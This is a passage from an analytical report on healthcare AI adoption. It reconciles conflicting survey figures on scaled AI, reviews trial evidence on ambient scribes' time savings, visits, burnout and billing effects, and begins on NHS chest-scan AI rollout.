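None of this is reason to think the answers are false. KPMG can serve its interest by asking a demanding question and reporting the replies honestly, and a firm that earns much of its income from auditing other companies' accounts would risk a great deal by inventing data. The chief executives mostly have an incentive to overstate their progress, not understate it. The survey of US technology leaders that Becker's Hospital Review promoted also produced a very low figure, 4%.

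### How far off the 2% could be

Only two of the hundred leaders chose the top answer, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the evidence that the share is small is much stronger. The upper end of the interval, 7%, is still a small minority, and the share would remain small even with a fairly serious recruitment problem. If leaders who had fully scaled AI were half as likely as others to take part, 7% of those willing to respond would correspond to about 13% of the whole group.

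If half of the group had fully scaled AI, those leaders would have to have been about 49 times less likely than the others to take part, or nearly all of them would have to have understated their progress. Even at the top of the interval, they would have to have been about 13 times less likely to take part. Neither explanation is believable for large healthcare organisations. The survey can't support a similar estimate for small practices and care homes, because KPMG almost certainly didn't ask them.

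## Why other surveys report far more AI in healthcare

In the healthcare edition of KPMG's Global tech report, dated May 2026, 13% of 128 senior healthcare executives chose the highest level of AI adoption the survey offered. The 2% figure appeared six months later. Other surveys from 2026 give figures ranging from about a quarter of healthcare businesses to four-fifths of doctors. Most of these figures can be true together because the surveys measured different things.

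### KPMG's two surveys of healthcare leaders

The 128 respondents to the Global tech report were technology leaders, such as chief information officers, chief data officers and chief AI officers, in organisations with annual revenue above US$1 billion. They chose from four levels of adoption. Several levels refer to "use cases", which are particular jobs an organisation uses AI for, such as drafting notes or coding bills. The right-hand column shows the answers of the 2,500 technology executives in KPMG's all-industry edition.

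| Level of AI adoption | Healthcare | All industries |
|---|---|---|
| AI use cases in production at scale, delivering a return on investment across multiple use cases | 13% | 24% |
| Strategic investment, with some AI use cases running across the organisation and returning business value | 66% | 50% |
| Multiple tests and a few use cases in production, but no return on investment yet | 17% | 21% |
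| A few tests, and some use cases identified | 4% | 5% |

KPMG describes the 66% as the share actively deploying AI, up from 32% a year earlier. Seventy-six per cent of the executives expected to be deploying AI at scale within twelve months, the highest share of any industry KPMG surveyed.

The healthcare edition gives no dates for its fieldwork. The all-industry edition states that KPMG did the research in 2025, and IT Brief UK's *KPMG report warns AI scale-up lags lofty ambitions* (2026) reported the results on 22 January 2026. About 250 of the all-industry edition's 2,500 respondents (10%) work in healthcare and life sciences, and the healthcare edition's 128 respondents are probably among them. If so, the 13% figure dates from 2025, while the 2% figure dates from August and September 2026.

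If the two figures were treated as one series, they would show scaled AI in healthcare falling by about 85% in roughly a year. Over a similar period, the share of US health care and social assistance businesses using any AI rose from 18% to about 25%. Both trends could be real only if most hospitals with AI at scale had switched it off or lost the benefits while other providers adopted it.

A fall is possible. In KPMG's all-industry survey, the share at the top level dropped from 31% to 24% between editions, even though the second level grew from 43% to 50%. Some executives may have become stricter about what counts as scale, or KPMG may have reached a different mix of companies. But the drop from 13% to 2% is much steeper than that loss of less than a quarter, and it comes from two different questions, while the all-industry question stayed the same.

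### Whether chance explains the gap

About 17 of the 128 technology leaders chose the top level in the Global tech report, and 2 of the 100 chief executives chose the top answer in the Healthcare CEO Outlook. A two-proportion test starts by supposing that the true share is the same in both groups. The best estimate of that common share pools the answers, which gives 19 out of 228, or 8.3%. The standard error, a measure of how far apart chance alone typically puts two samples of these sizes, is then

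√(0.083 × 0.917 × (1/100 + 1/128)) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

The actual gap is 11.3 points, or about 3.1 standard errors. If the true shares were equal, random samples would differ by at least this much, in either direction, only about once in 450 times. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when one of the counts is as small as two, gives a figure of about once in 360. So if the samples were random, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

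The gap's existence is much more certain than its size, which could be anywhere from about 4 to 18 points. The test result also depends on very few people. If six chief executives had chosen the top answer instead of two, z would have been about 1.8, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Neither sample is likely to be random, so part of the gap may come from how KPMG recruited the two groups.

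### Different wording, different respondents

The Global tech report defines its top level by use cases, while the Healthcare CEO Outlook defines its top answer by the organisation's core workflows. A hospital group might have an ambient scribe in every clinic and AI in its billing office, both paying for themselves. Its technology chief could truthfully report AI "in production at scale" with returns across multiple use cases, but its chief executive could not claim AI across the core workflows if scheduling and nursing still worked as before.

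KPMG uses the term "returns" broadly, so the condition about returns in the Global tech report may be less strict than it looks. When KPMG asked about returns on digital technology in general, it counted efficiency gains, productivity improvements and reductions in risk as well as revenue and cost savings. An executive who applied the same definition to AI could count the hours staff saved, even if the organisation's finances had not changed.

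The all-industry edition shows how much wording alone can matter, because KPMG asked the same 2,500 executives about AI twice. On the adoption question, 24% chose the top level. On a question about the maturity of ten kinds of technology, only 10% described their AI and automation as "fully scaled and continually evolving". Another 42% said they were on track with scaling up, and 35% had funding but faced obstacles. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second question also covers automation, but more than half of those who chose the top level on the first question seem to have avoided the phrase "fully scaled" on the second. If a similar change of wording had the same effect in healthcare, it would reduce 13% to about 5%, which is within the range of true values compatible with KPMG's 2%.

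The 4% in the survey that Becker's Hospital Review promoted supports this explanation. The hospital software vendor Qventus evidently ran that survey, since its report *The AI Pilot-to-Payoff Gap Is Widening* (2026) gives the same result. The respondents do the same kind of job as those in the Global tech report, but they answered a question closer to the one KPMG put to chief executives, and their answer was close to the chief executives' answer. However, the sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference between 4% and 13%.

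Wording does not fully explain the difference, because the two groups of KPMG respondents also disagree lower down the scale. In the Global tech report, 79% of technology leaders were in the top two levels, which means their organisations were getting some value from AI. In the Healthcare CEO Outlook, 59% of chief executives chose an answer above experiments and limited impact. The wording at this threshold is fairly similar, with AI use cases "returning business value" in one survey and "tangible positive results beginning to emerge" in the other. The 20-point gap is again too large to be chance (z ≈ 3.3), and the later survey has the lower figure, although another year of work on AI should have raised it.

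Technology leaders may give more favourable answers because they know about more of the tools, or because they are responsible for making them work. Seniority alone would probably have made chief executives the most positive. Across all industries, 80% of top executives told KPMG that their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 68% of senior technology managers.

Organisation size may also have contributed. All organisations in the healthcare edition of the Global tech report had revenue above US$1 billion, while the minimum for the Healthcare CEO Outlook was very probably US$500 million. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey of all industries, found that 54% of respondents at organisations with revenue of at least US$1 billion were scaling AI across the enterprise, against a third at smaller ones. If healthcare follows the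 same pattern, the technology leaders' organisations would be somewhat further along than the CEOs'.

### What the other surveys count

Some of the highest figures measure AI use by individuals rather than organisations. In early 2026, 81% of US doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA) said they used AI professionally, up from 38% in its first survey on the subject in 2023, according to Garewal. Doctors can use AI without waiting for their hospital to adopt it, so this share can grow much faster than any measure of hospital adoption.

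Official statistics count businesses, and their figures are far lower. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks employers whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to healthcare organisations, collects the results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance, 27.6% of businesses said they had used AI between 21 September and 4 October 2026, and 63.0% said they had not.

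The 27.6% is unusually high. The survey before it gave 24.8%, and the next two, after the Census Bureau reworded its question, gave 24.6% and 25.3%. In the three survey periods that almost exactly match KPMG's fieldwork for the Healthcare CEO Outlook, the share was between 24.7% and 25.5%, so "about a quarter" is a safer description than 28%.

This official figure is so much lower than the AMA's mainly because a two-person practice counts as much as a hospital group. For example, if one hospital with 900 staff used AI and nine practices with ten staff each didn't, only 10% of the businesses would use AI, but 91% of the staff would work for one that did. The sector also includes social assistance businesses such as child care. According to Kent Applied, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. A business that tried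 AI in the spring and gave up, or used it last month but not in the past fortnight, counts as not using it.

Surveys of health systems leave out small practices and also report high figures. Garewal cites a survey of 120 US health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights, in which 75% had implemented at least one AI tool or planned to. That figure would include a system that had no AI tools but planned to buy a scribe. Clinical note-taking was the most common use, at 68%.

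Two surveys about billing and payment show the effect of counting intentions more clearly. Both involved the Healthcare Financial Management Association, a US professional body. In the first, of 519 finance and billing leaders, 80% of health systems were exploring, piloting or implementing generative AI for this work in 2025. In the second, 37% were using it. The samples differ, but much of the gap is probably due to the first survey including health systems that were only "exploring" AI, which can mean little more than a few meetings with vendors.

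Some news figures about "scaling" describe difficulties with scaling AI rather than how much has been scaled. The technology services company Kyndryl found that 76% of healthcare organisations have more AI pilots than they can scale, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Healthcare AI pilots outpace sector's regulatory readiness* (2026). The article gives no sample size. The 76% would include a hospital with three pilots and the staff to extend only one, but also a hospital with twenty tools in general use and thirty more on trial, if it couldn't scale all thirty. The figure is therefore compatible with almost any share of organisations having scaled AI. Kyndryl also has a product to promote, since it publicised software for automating compliance alongside the report.

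In November 2026, Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to hospitals, published a report based on a survey of healthcare executives. *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of them had faced integration and deployment challenges. An organisation only meets such challenges once it tries to connect AI to its other systems, so the remaining 40% or so may come from organisations that did this smoothly as well as ones that hardly tried.

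Of the technology leaders KPMG surveyed, 86% also said they were embedding AI into workflows, services and value streams, which seems to contradict the 2%. But "embedding" describes work in progress, so a leader whose hospital has begun in one department could agree. Among the same 128 people, 79% reported getting some value from AI and 13% reported having it at scale with several returns.

In RSM's survey, 40% of the 70 healthcare respondents reported full AI integration, which is the hardest result to reconcile with KPMG's 2%. The small sample doesn't explain the gap, because the true share could be from about 29% to 52% after allowing for sampling error. RSM's wording differs from KPMG's only in leaving out the condition about benefits. Adding that condition seems unlikely to reduce 40% to 2% by itself, unless very few of those organisations had measured any benefits. It could still exclude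 many organisations, since Qventus reports that 80% of health-system technology leaders struggle to quantify the return on their AI and 39% have no process for benchmarking it.

The smaller size of RSM's organisations is a doubtful explanation for the gap, because the evidence on size conflicts. KPMG found that smaller companies got higher returns on digital technology, which it linked to fewer silos and simpler systems, but McKinsey's results suggest that large companies are further ahead in scaling AI. RSM's respondents may have used the word "full" more loosely. RSM also reported that 84% had partly or fully integrated AI, but that figure excludes organisations that don't use AI, so it is higher than the share of all healthcare organisations would be.

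The table orders the main results from individual use to the strictest definitions of scaled AI. Where these accounts don't include a survey's dates, the table gives the publication date.

| What the figure counts | Who answered | Date | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who use AI professionally | 1,692 US doctors (AMA) | January–February 2026 | 81% | Garewal |
| Businesses that used AI in any function in the last two weeks | US health care and social assistance employers (Census Bureau) | 21 September–4 October 2026 | 27.6% | Kent Applied |
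| Health systems that have, or plan to have, at least one AI tool | Executives at 120 US health systems (Eliciting Insights) | Published by July 2026 | 75% | Garewal |
| Organisations with more AI pilots than they can scale | Healthcare organisations, number not given (Kyndryl) | Published March 2026 | 76% | SecurityBrief UK |
| Executives who have faced integration and deployment challenges | Healthcare executives (Google Cloud) | Published November 2026 | Nearly 60% | Hughes |
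| Full AI integration across core processes | 70 respondents in mid-sized healthcare organisations | 2026 | 40% | RSM |
| AI use cases in production at scale, with returns from several | 128 healthcare technology leaders | Probably 2025 | 13% | KPMG |
| Scaled AI with measurable outcomes | More than 60 health-system technology leaders | 2026 | 4% | Qventus |
| Fully scaled AI, with measurable benefits across core workflows | 100 healthcare chief executives | August–September 2026 | 2% | ICT&health |

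### Whether healthcare is behind other industries

The 2% figure alone cannot show that healthcare lags behind other industries. That would require a comparison, and there seems to be no published answer to the same question from all 1,400 chief executives in the Global CEO Outlook. If 2% of the chief executives of banks and retailers had also chosen the top answer, healthcare would be level with them.

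US healthcare businesses are about as likely to use AI at all as US employers overall. In the last Census Bureau survey before the question changed, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, against 24.6% of all US employers. Kent Applied's twelve-week averages, which smooth out jumps between surveys, show the sector's lead shrinking from 2.9 percentage points in the winter of 2025–26 to 1.8 points between July and October. In the latest survey with the new wording, the figures were 25.3% and 25.0%.

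These statistics fit poorly with the claim in Qventus's white paper that healthcare is deploying AI at more than twice the rate of the broader economy. Qventus may be using a narrower definition of deployment or looking at larger organisations. It also puts healthcare's spending on AI at $1.4 billion in 2025, nearly triple the 2024 figure, so spending may be growing much faster than the number of users.

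The closest comparison for scaled AI is between the two editions of the Global tech report, which used the same four levels. Of the 128 healthcare technology leaders, 13% chose the top level, compared with 24% of the 2,500 respondents across all industries. This 11-point gap is again larger than chance would normally produce. KPMG also found that 35% of the healthcare executives called their organisation an early adopter of technology, one of the lowest shares of any industry, while 55% called it a "fast follower".

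The two editions cover different kinds of organisation, however. The revenue threshold was US$100 million in the all-industry edition and US$1 billion in the healthcare one. Financial services firms made up 31% of the all-industry respondents, so the 24% figure depends heavily on banks and insurers. Healthcare might look quite ordinary compared with government, another sector with many public bodies and old computer systems.

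When the top two levels are combined, 79% of the healthcare executives were getting business value from AI, compared with 74% of all executives. That difference is small enough to be chance. So healthcare organisations seem about as likely as others to have some useful AI, but less likely to have it at scale with returns from several uses.

Healthcare organisations may lack the returns. Fifty-seven per cent of the healthcare executives reported recovering between 91% and 100% of their spending on digital technology, and 30% recovered more than they spent. The average across all industries was 200%. These figures cover all digital technology, not only AI, but an organisation that barely recovers its technology spending will have trouble reporting returns from multiple AI projects. Measurement may add to the problem, since 69% of healthcare executives told KPMG that traditional performance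 indicators are not sufficient for AI, and 58% of executives across all industries said the same of traditional measures of return.

McKinsey's figures include organisations at an earlier stage of adoption than KPMG's 2%. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 44% of organisations are scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. A company that is scaling AI may be far from finished, while KPMG's 2% covers only chief executives who said they had finished and had measurable benefits. A better match for McKinsey's 44% is the 59% of healthcare chief executives who reported more than experiments or limited impact, though the two questions are still too different to show that healthcare is ahead.

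Trouble scaling AI is common outside healthcare too. *Nearly Nine in Ten CEOs See Some Cost or Revenue Benefits* (2026), a Boston Consulting Group release about chief executives in general, reports that nearly nine in ten companies see benefits from AI in targeted areas, but most are struggling to scale it. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, and 56% said it did so in three or more. Thirty-seven per cent attributed any operating profit to AI. Only about 6% met McKinsey's definition of a high performer, which requires AI to account for at least 5% of operating profit and the respondent to call its impact significant. This profit-based definition would suit few public hospitals, but it shows that a demanding test leaves a single-digit share in other industries as well.

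## How saved time does or does not become more treatment

Beccy Fenton argues that healthcare organisations must redesign how they deliver care, because separate AI applications will not be enough. ICT&health supports this by arguing that the time ambient scribes save clinicians on documentation leads to more treatment only if the organisation redeploys it and removes the next bottleneck. The article concludes that increasing capacity (the number of patients an organisation can treat in a given time at a given quality) requires changing the entire care pathway.

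Fenton was concerned about capacity before the 2026 survey. In KPMG's *2025 Healthcare CEO Outlook*, she wrote that surging demand for public services forces governments to make trade-offs between health, education and defence. She called productivity "the key to survival for every healthcare organization, public or private".

### A worked example

*AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes a study in which a scribe saved clinicians two minutes per patient, or 20% of their documentation time. With that saving, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 20 minutes each would gain 40 minutes a day, enough for two more visits.

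However, the doctor saves the 40 minutes two at a time, over 20 visits. To fit in the two extra patients, the clinic has to shorten its appointments from 20 minutes to 18. The 22 visits then take 396 minutes, slightly less than the 400 that 20 visits took before. If the clinic leaves the schedule alone, the doctor will finish each visit two minutes early and probably answer messages. The example also assumes that the doctor writes notes during the visit. A doctor who writes them at home would get the 40 minutes back in the evening, when the clinic is closed.

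Now suppose every patient needs a scan before treatment, and the clinic's scanner is already full at 20 patients a day. The doctor now refers 22 patients a day, but only 20 can be scanned and treated, as before. The other two join a queue. After 50 working days, 100 people are waiting, which is five days' work for the scanner. The scribe has lengthened the wait for scans without increasing the number of patients treated.

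In general, a pathway's throughput, the number of patients who complete it in a given time, can't exceed the capacity of its slowest stage. Here it is min(22, 20) = 20 patients a day. A second scanner would raise it to 22, or to 21 if the treatment room could handle only 21.

This rule is hard to dispute, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one in ICT&health. The clinic needs to expand only its slowest stage, which may be a single machine. If the doctor is the slowest stage and the scanner has free slots, a scribe and a new appointment schedule are enough to treat 10% more patients.

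Many patients also need nothing after the visit. If 5 of the original 20 need a scan, and the scanner has five slots for them, a day with 22 patients will on average include 5.5 who need one. Five are scanned and the 16.5 who don't need a scan are finished, so 21.5 patients complete their care instead of 20. Redesigning the whole pathway makes more sense for conditions such as cancer, where patients pass through many stages and each improvement may soon expose another bottleneck.

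KPMG suggests in its Global tech report that AI could also help at other stages, by carrying out remotely the pre-operative assessments that nurses usually do and by directing people with minor symptoms away from emergency departments. By the same rule, these tools would raise throughput only where nurses or emergency departments are the bottleneck.

### Kinds of benefit

More treatment is only one benefit an organisation might measure. KPMG's top answer requires measurable benefits but doesn't specify which kind, and the main kinds go to different people.

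| Benefit | Typical measure | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent on notes per working day | Clinicians |
| Staff wellbeing | Burnout and exhaustion scores | Clinicians, and their employer if fewer leave |
| Income | Billing per clinician | The hospital or clinic, often at the payer's expense |
| Patients treated | Visits, or patients who complete a pathway | Patients who would otherwise wait |
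| Health outcomes | Survival, complications, recovery | Patients |

A tool can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. The best evidence comes from randomised trials of ambient scribes.

### How much time scribes save

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran one of these trials with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. They randomly assigned each physician to Microsoft's scribe DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla, or a control group that wrote notes as usual. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that over two months, the time Nabla users spent on each note fell by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The time DAX users spent fell by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

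The saving looks smaller in seconds. Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group also became 18 seconds faster, so the scribe probably accounts for only about 23 of the 41 seconds saved. That would save the doctor in the worked example less than eight minutes a day, too little for another visit.

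This is partly because the physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit. At that rate, a doctor who used the scribe with all 20 patients in a day would save 26 minutes.

In a trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system, clinicians used the scribe more and saved more time. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received Abridge's scribe in three randomly assigned waves. In this stepped-wedge design, those still waiting served as the comparison group, and every participant could eventually have the tool.

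Time on notes fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. When Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme 0.5% of observations, the saving was still about 20 minutes. The participants were volunteers who used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes, so less keen staff might save less.

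The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025. Of these, 1,809 received access to a scribe, usually because they had asked for it. The study used difference-in-differences, which here meant comparing changes in these clinicians' time use and visit numbers with changes among colleagues without access over the same period.

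Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 minutes (10%) less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Their total time in the electronic health record fell by only 13.4 minutes. The researchers suggest that clinicians may spend some of the saved time checking notes, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results. Before having a scribe, clinicians spent about three and a half hours in the record outside working hours for every eight scheduled hours, and this did not change significantly.

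The doctor in the worked example has 400 minutes of scheduled visits a day. At the rate in this study, the scribe would save that doctor about 13 minutes on notes, a third of the 40 minutes in the example.

Not every study found a clear saving. *Does AI make clinicians more efficient?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study at Atrium Health in North Carolina that compared 112 primary care clinicians who used DAX Copilot in mid-2023 with 103 who didn't. The study found no significant difference in use of the record system or in financial results, though the tool may well have improved since then. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, rates the evidence on documentation time as low certainty. It estimates a reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, but the interval runs from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of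 0.61.

Clinicians' impressions are more favourable than these measurements. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), the vast majority of physicians believed the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but the largest actual savings went to those who had previously spent relatively long on notes. A hospital with limited licences would therefore save the most time by offering them to its slowest note-writers. It should also measure the savings from the record system's logs, because a survey of its doctors could overstate them.

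### Whether clinicians see more patients

Rotenstein and colleagues also found that clinicians with a scribe had 0.49 more visits a week than they would have had if their visits had followed the same trend as those of clinicians without one. That is an increase of 1.7%, compared with 10% more patients in the worked example. Before adjustment, weekly visits fell in both groups, by 1.5 among clinicians with a scribe and 1.8 among the others, so the additional visits are mostly visits that clinicians with a scribe did not lose.

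The results for different types of clinician show that a larger saving of time does not reliably bring more visits.

| Clinicians with a scribe | Change in documentation time per 8 scheduled patient hours | Change in visits per week (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −16.0 minutes | +0.49 (0.17 to 0.81) |
| Primary care | −26.9 minutes | +0.18 (−0.47 to 0.83) |
| Medical specialties | −12.5 minutes | +0.67 (0.29 to 1.05) |
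| Surgical specialties | −7.0 minutes | +0.37 (−0.28 to 1.01) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −27.6 minutes | +1.94 (0.95 to 2.94) |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | −27.3 minutes | +1.02 (0.48 to 1.57) |

Primary care clinicians saved more than twice as much time as medical specialists, yet only the specialists had a clear increase in visits. The two groups' intervals for visits overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. But if saved time automatically turned into visits, primary care should have had a much larger increase. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved about as much time as primary care clinicians and saw nearly two more patients a week, perhaps because their schedules had more room.

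None of the five health systems required clinicians to book more patients in exchange for a scribe. The study therefore shows that when organisations let clinicians decide how to use the saved time, very little of it goes into visits. This fits the claim that organisations have to redeploy saved time deliberately, but the study doesn't show how many more patients they would treat if they did.

A smaller study at the University of Chicago Medical Center, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, had a similar result. Volunteers used Abridge's scribe in a three-month pilot in 2024. The 125 users spent less time on notes than 478 comparable colleagues, but the number of office visits they completed each month did not change. The average length of an appointment also stayed the same, so the clinic had no new slots to offer.

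Vendors and hospitals are more optimistic. Microsoft reported that clinicians at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago spent 24% less time on notes with DAX and could see an average of 11.3 more patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds*. The article gives no time period for the 11.3, so that figure is hard to compare with the 0.49 a week. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists greater appointment capacity among the things AI documentation and billing tools can "ultimately" achieve.

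These studies count visits, so they can't test the claim about bottlenecks. If a patient saw a specialist a week sooner but then waited a month longer for a scan, the studies would still record an extra visit. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow patients through to the end of treatment. They could, for example, give one group of clinics only scribes and another group scribes, a shorter appointment schedule and more scanning slots, then compare how many patients each group finished treating.

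### Wellbeing, errors and health

There is stronger evidence that AI scribes improve clinicians' wellbeing than that they increase visits. In the UCLA trial, clinicians using either scribe had burnout scores that improved by about 7% relative to the control group. DAX users felt better even though the trial found no significant reduction in the time they spent on notes. They may have found correcting a draft less tiring than writing from nothing, even when it took as long.

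In Wisconsin, the share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment also rose, but not significantly. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten participants, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the software. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a 2026 review, describes another randomised trial, in which clinicians tried two scribes in turn, had less burnout and spent less time on notes.

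*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* also found that burnout fell, from 51.9% to 38.8%, among 263 clinicians in six US health systems after 30 days with a scribe. This study is weaker because it had no control group. Some of the fall could come from the novelty of the tool or from clinicians who began the study in an unusually bad month.

Better wellbeing could eventually increase capacity if it keeps doctors from leaving. A clinic with 60 doctors that keeps one who would otherwise have left avoids losing about 1.7% of its visits for as long as it would have taken to find a replacement. That is as much as scribes added in the five-system study. But nobody has shown that scribes keep doctors in their jobs, and the trials were far too short to find out.

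Errors could cancel some of these benefits. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that notes from both scribes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often missing information or wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) warns that such mistakes are hard to detect and can lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Checking the notes carefully makes these mistakes less likely to harm a patient but uses some of the time the scribe saved.

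The Wisconsin team monitored quality by having a language model grade 7,966 notes. The average scores were 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, apparently out of 5. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor can update the scribe without notice, so a hospital that tested it in week 2 can't be sure it still works the same way in week 15.

None of these trials measured whether patients became healthier. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin often said that clinicians were more attentive and explained things more clearly, but the team interviewed only 20 of the 856 people it invited, and those who agreed may have had better experiences than the rest. Even a large effect on health would be hard to detect, because a visit note is only one of many things that affect recovery.

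### Higher income for hospitals, higher costs for payers

US doctors bill office visits at five levels of complexity, and insurers pay more for the higher ones. A scribe can raise a hospital's income without any extra patients if its fuller notes justify a higher level. The estimates of this extra income vary widely:

- Rotenstein and colleagues put it at $167 per clinician per month. They used Medicare's payment rates and counted only visit fees, so they regard the figure as a lower bound.
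- Physicians at the University of California, San Francisco brought in about $3,000 more a year, or $250 a month, according to Advisory Board (2026).
- One health system gained $1,004 per provider per month. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, takes this figure from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products.

A researcher interviewed by NIHCM, a US healthcare research foundation, said a scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month. At that price, the scribe would lose money under either of the lower estimates and make a good profit under the highest. A finance chief could therefore call the same tool a failure in one hospital and a success in another, even if it saved doctors the same amount of time in both.

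The extra income is a cost to whoever pays the bill. Advisory Board reports that when insurers reduce a bill for a complex visit by one level, the payment falls by about $50 on average. At that rate, a doctor would bring in an extra $1,004 a month by billing about 20 visits one level higher, or roughly one each working day. The insurer would pay that much more for the same treatment. At Kaiser Permanente, which insures the members it treats, much of the gain would move from one part of the organisation to another.

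Blue Cross Blue Shield (BCBS), an association of US insurers, estimated that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million to costs through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). An earlier BCBS analysis covered three years of spending by plans with about 62 million members. It linked $663 million of hospital inpatient spending to AI coding tools and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding (Open Minds, *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*). The inpatient figure is about $11 per member over the three years.

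Hospitals and software companies dispute these conclusions. The AHA calls the claims unsubstantiated and says they ignore other reasons for more complex bills, such as an ageing population. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that companies that make billing tools blame the billing system itself. Hospitals, software companies and BCBS all have money at stake.

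More complex bills are not necessarily inflated, because doctors who were short of time may previously have left some of their work undocumented and billed too little for it. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that visits at six large health systems shifted towards higher billing levels between 2018 and 2024, and gives better documentation as the likely reason. Ambient scribes were not yet common for much of that period, so something else must explain at least part of the shift. In Wisconsin, professional coders judged that the final billing diagnoses matched AI-drafted notes better than human-written ones, with average scores of 6.87 and 5.94 out of 10.

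Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson institute, said insurers and providers privately accept that scribes are raising the complexity of bills. But she also told Axios in April 2026 that there were not yet good data for 2025, when scribes became widespread. It is therefore reasonable to believe that scribes raise costs for payers, but the dollar estimates are much less reliable.

The extra income may not last. Since 1 October 2025, the insurer Cigna has automatically reduced many claims for mid- and high-level visits by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher one, according to Digital Health Insights. Insurers can also offer lower rates when contracts come up for renewal. A hospital that bought scribes to bill more could then be left paying the monthly fee without the extra income, while one that bought them to reduce exhaustion would still get that benefit.

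Hospitals can also save money without billing more. At UW Health, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which reduced costs by $4.4 million. The hospital saves this money by buying less of a service, so insurers don't pay for it. The change probably adds little capacity, because clinicians who already had a human scribe are unlikely to gain much time from an AI one.

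### What executives say about returns

In the Healthcare CEO Outlook, 23% of the hundred chief executives expect a return on investment from AI within six to twelve months. Cancelling scribe contracts and billing more can produce returns that quickly. A hospital that has to buy a scanner, train staff to run it and reorganise its clinics would usually need longer before it could treat more patients. These executives may therefore be right about the financial return even if their organisations' capacity hardly changes in the first year.

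In the Global tech report, 30% of healthcare executives recovered more than they spent on digital technology in general, and 57% put their ROI at 91–100%. KPMG calls the 57% "at breakeven" in its key findings and "less than breakeven" a few pages later.

The confusion comes from how KPMG expresses ROI. Finance textbooks usually define it as the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost, so 0% is breakeven and 100% means the money has doubled. KPMG evidently divides what came back by what the organisation spent, so 100% is breakeven. A hospital group that spent $50 million and reported an ROI of 91–100% got back between $45.5 million and $50 million. Within that range, only organisations at exactly 100% broke even, and the published figures don't show how many did. KPMG also reports that most organisations break even after around 12 months, which fits the more favourable description better.

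AI's share of these returns is unclear. Healthcare leaders attributed half their digital value to foundational platforms such as electronic health records. Forty-five per cent of the executives said AI and similar technologies contributed 31–40% of the total value. Jonathan Di Michiel, a partner at KPMG Australia, expects ROI to "leap markedly" when organisations upgrade whole systems instead of running many small trials. The survey did not test this adviser's prediction by comparing organisations that had redesigned care with those that hadn't.

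## What keeps AI from spreading across an organisation, and whether slow spread is a failure

A tool that works in a pilot can take years to reach general use, as happened with chest-scan AI in England's National Health Service (NHS). In July 2023 the NHS launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, a £21 million programme to install this software in 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. The software reads chest X-rays or CT scans, and some versions also put urgent scans first.

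In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed the purchase and early rollout of these tools by interviewing staff and suppliers, watching meetings and reading 166 documents. Hospitals were due to start using the software in December 2023, but the first didn't start until May 2024. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 43 trusts were using it. About a third still weren't, although they had money and national support to install it.

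### Where a rollout can stall

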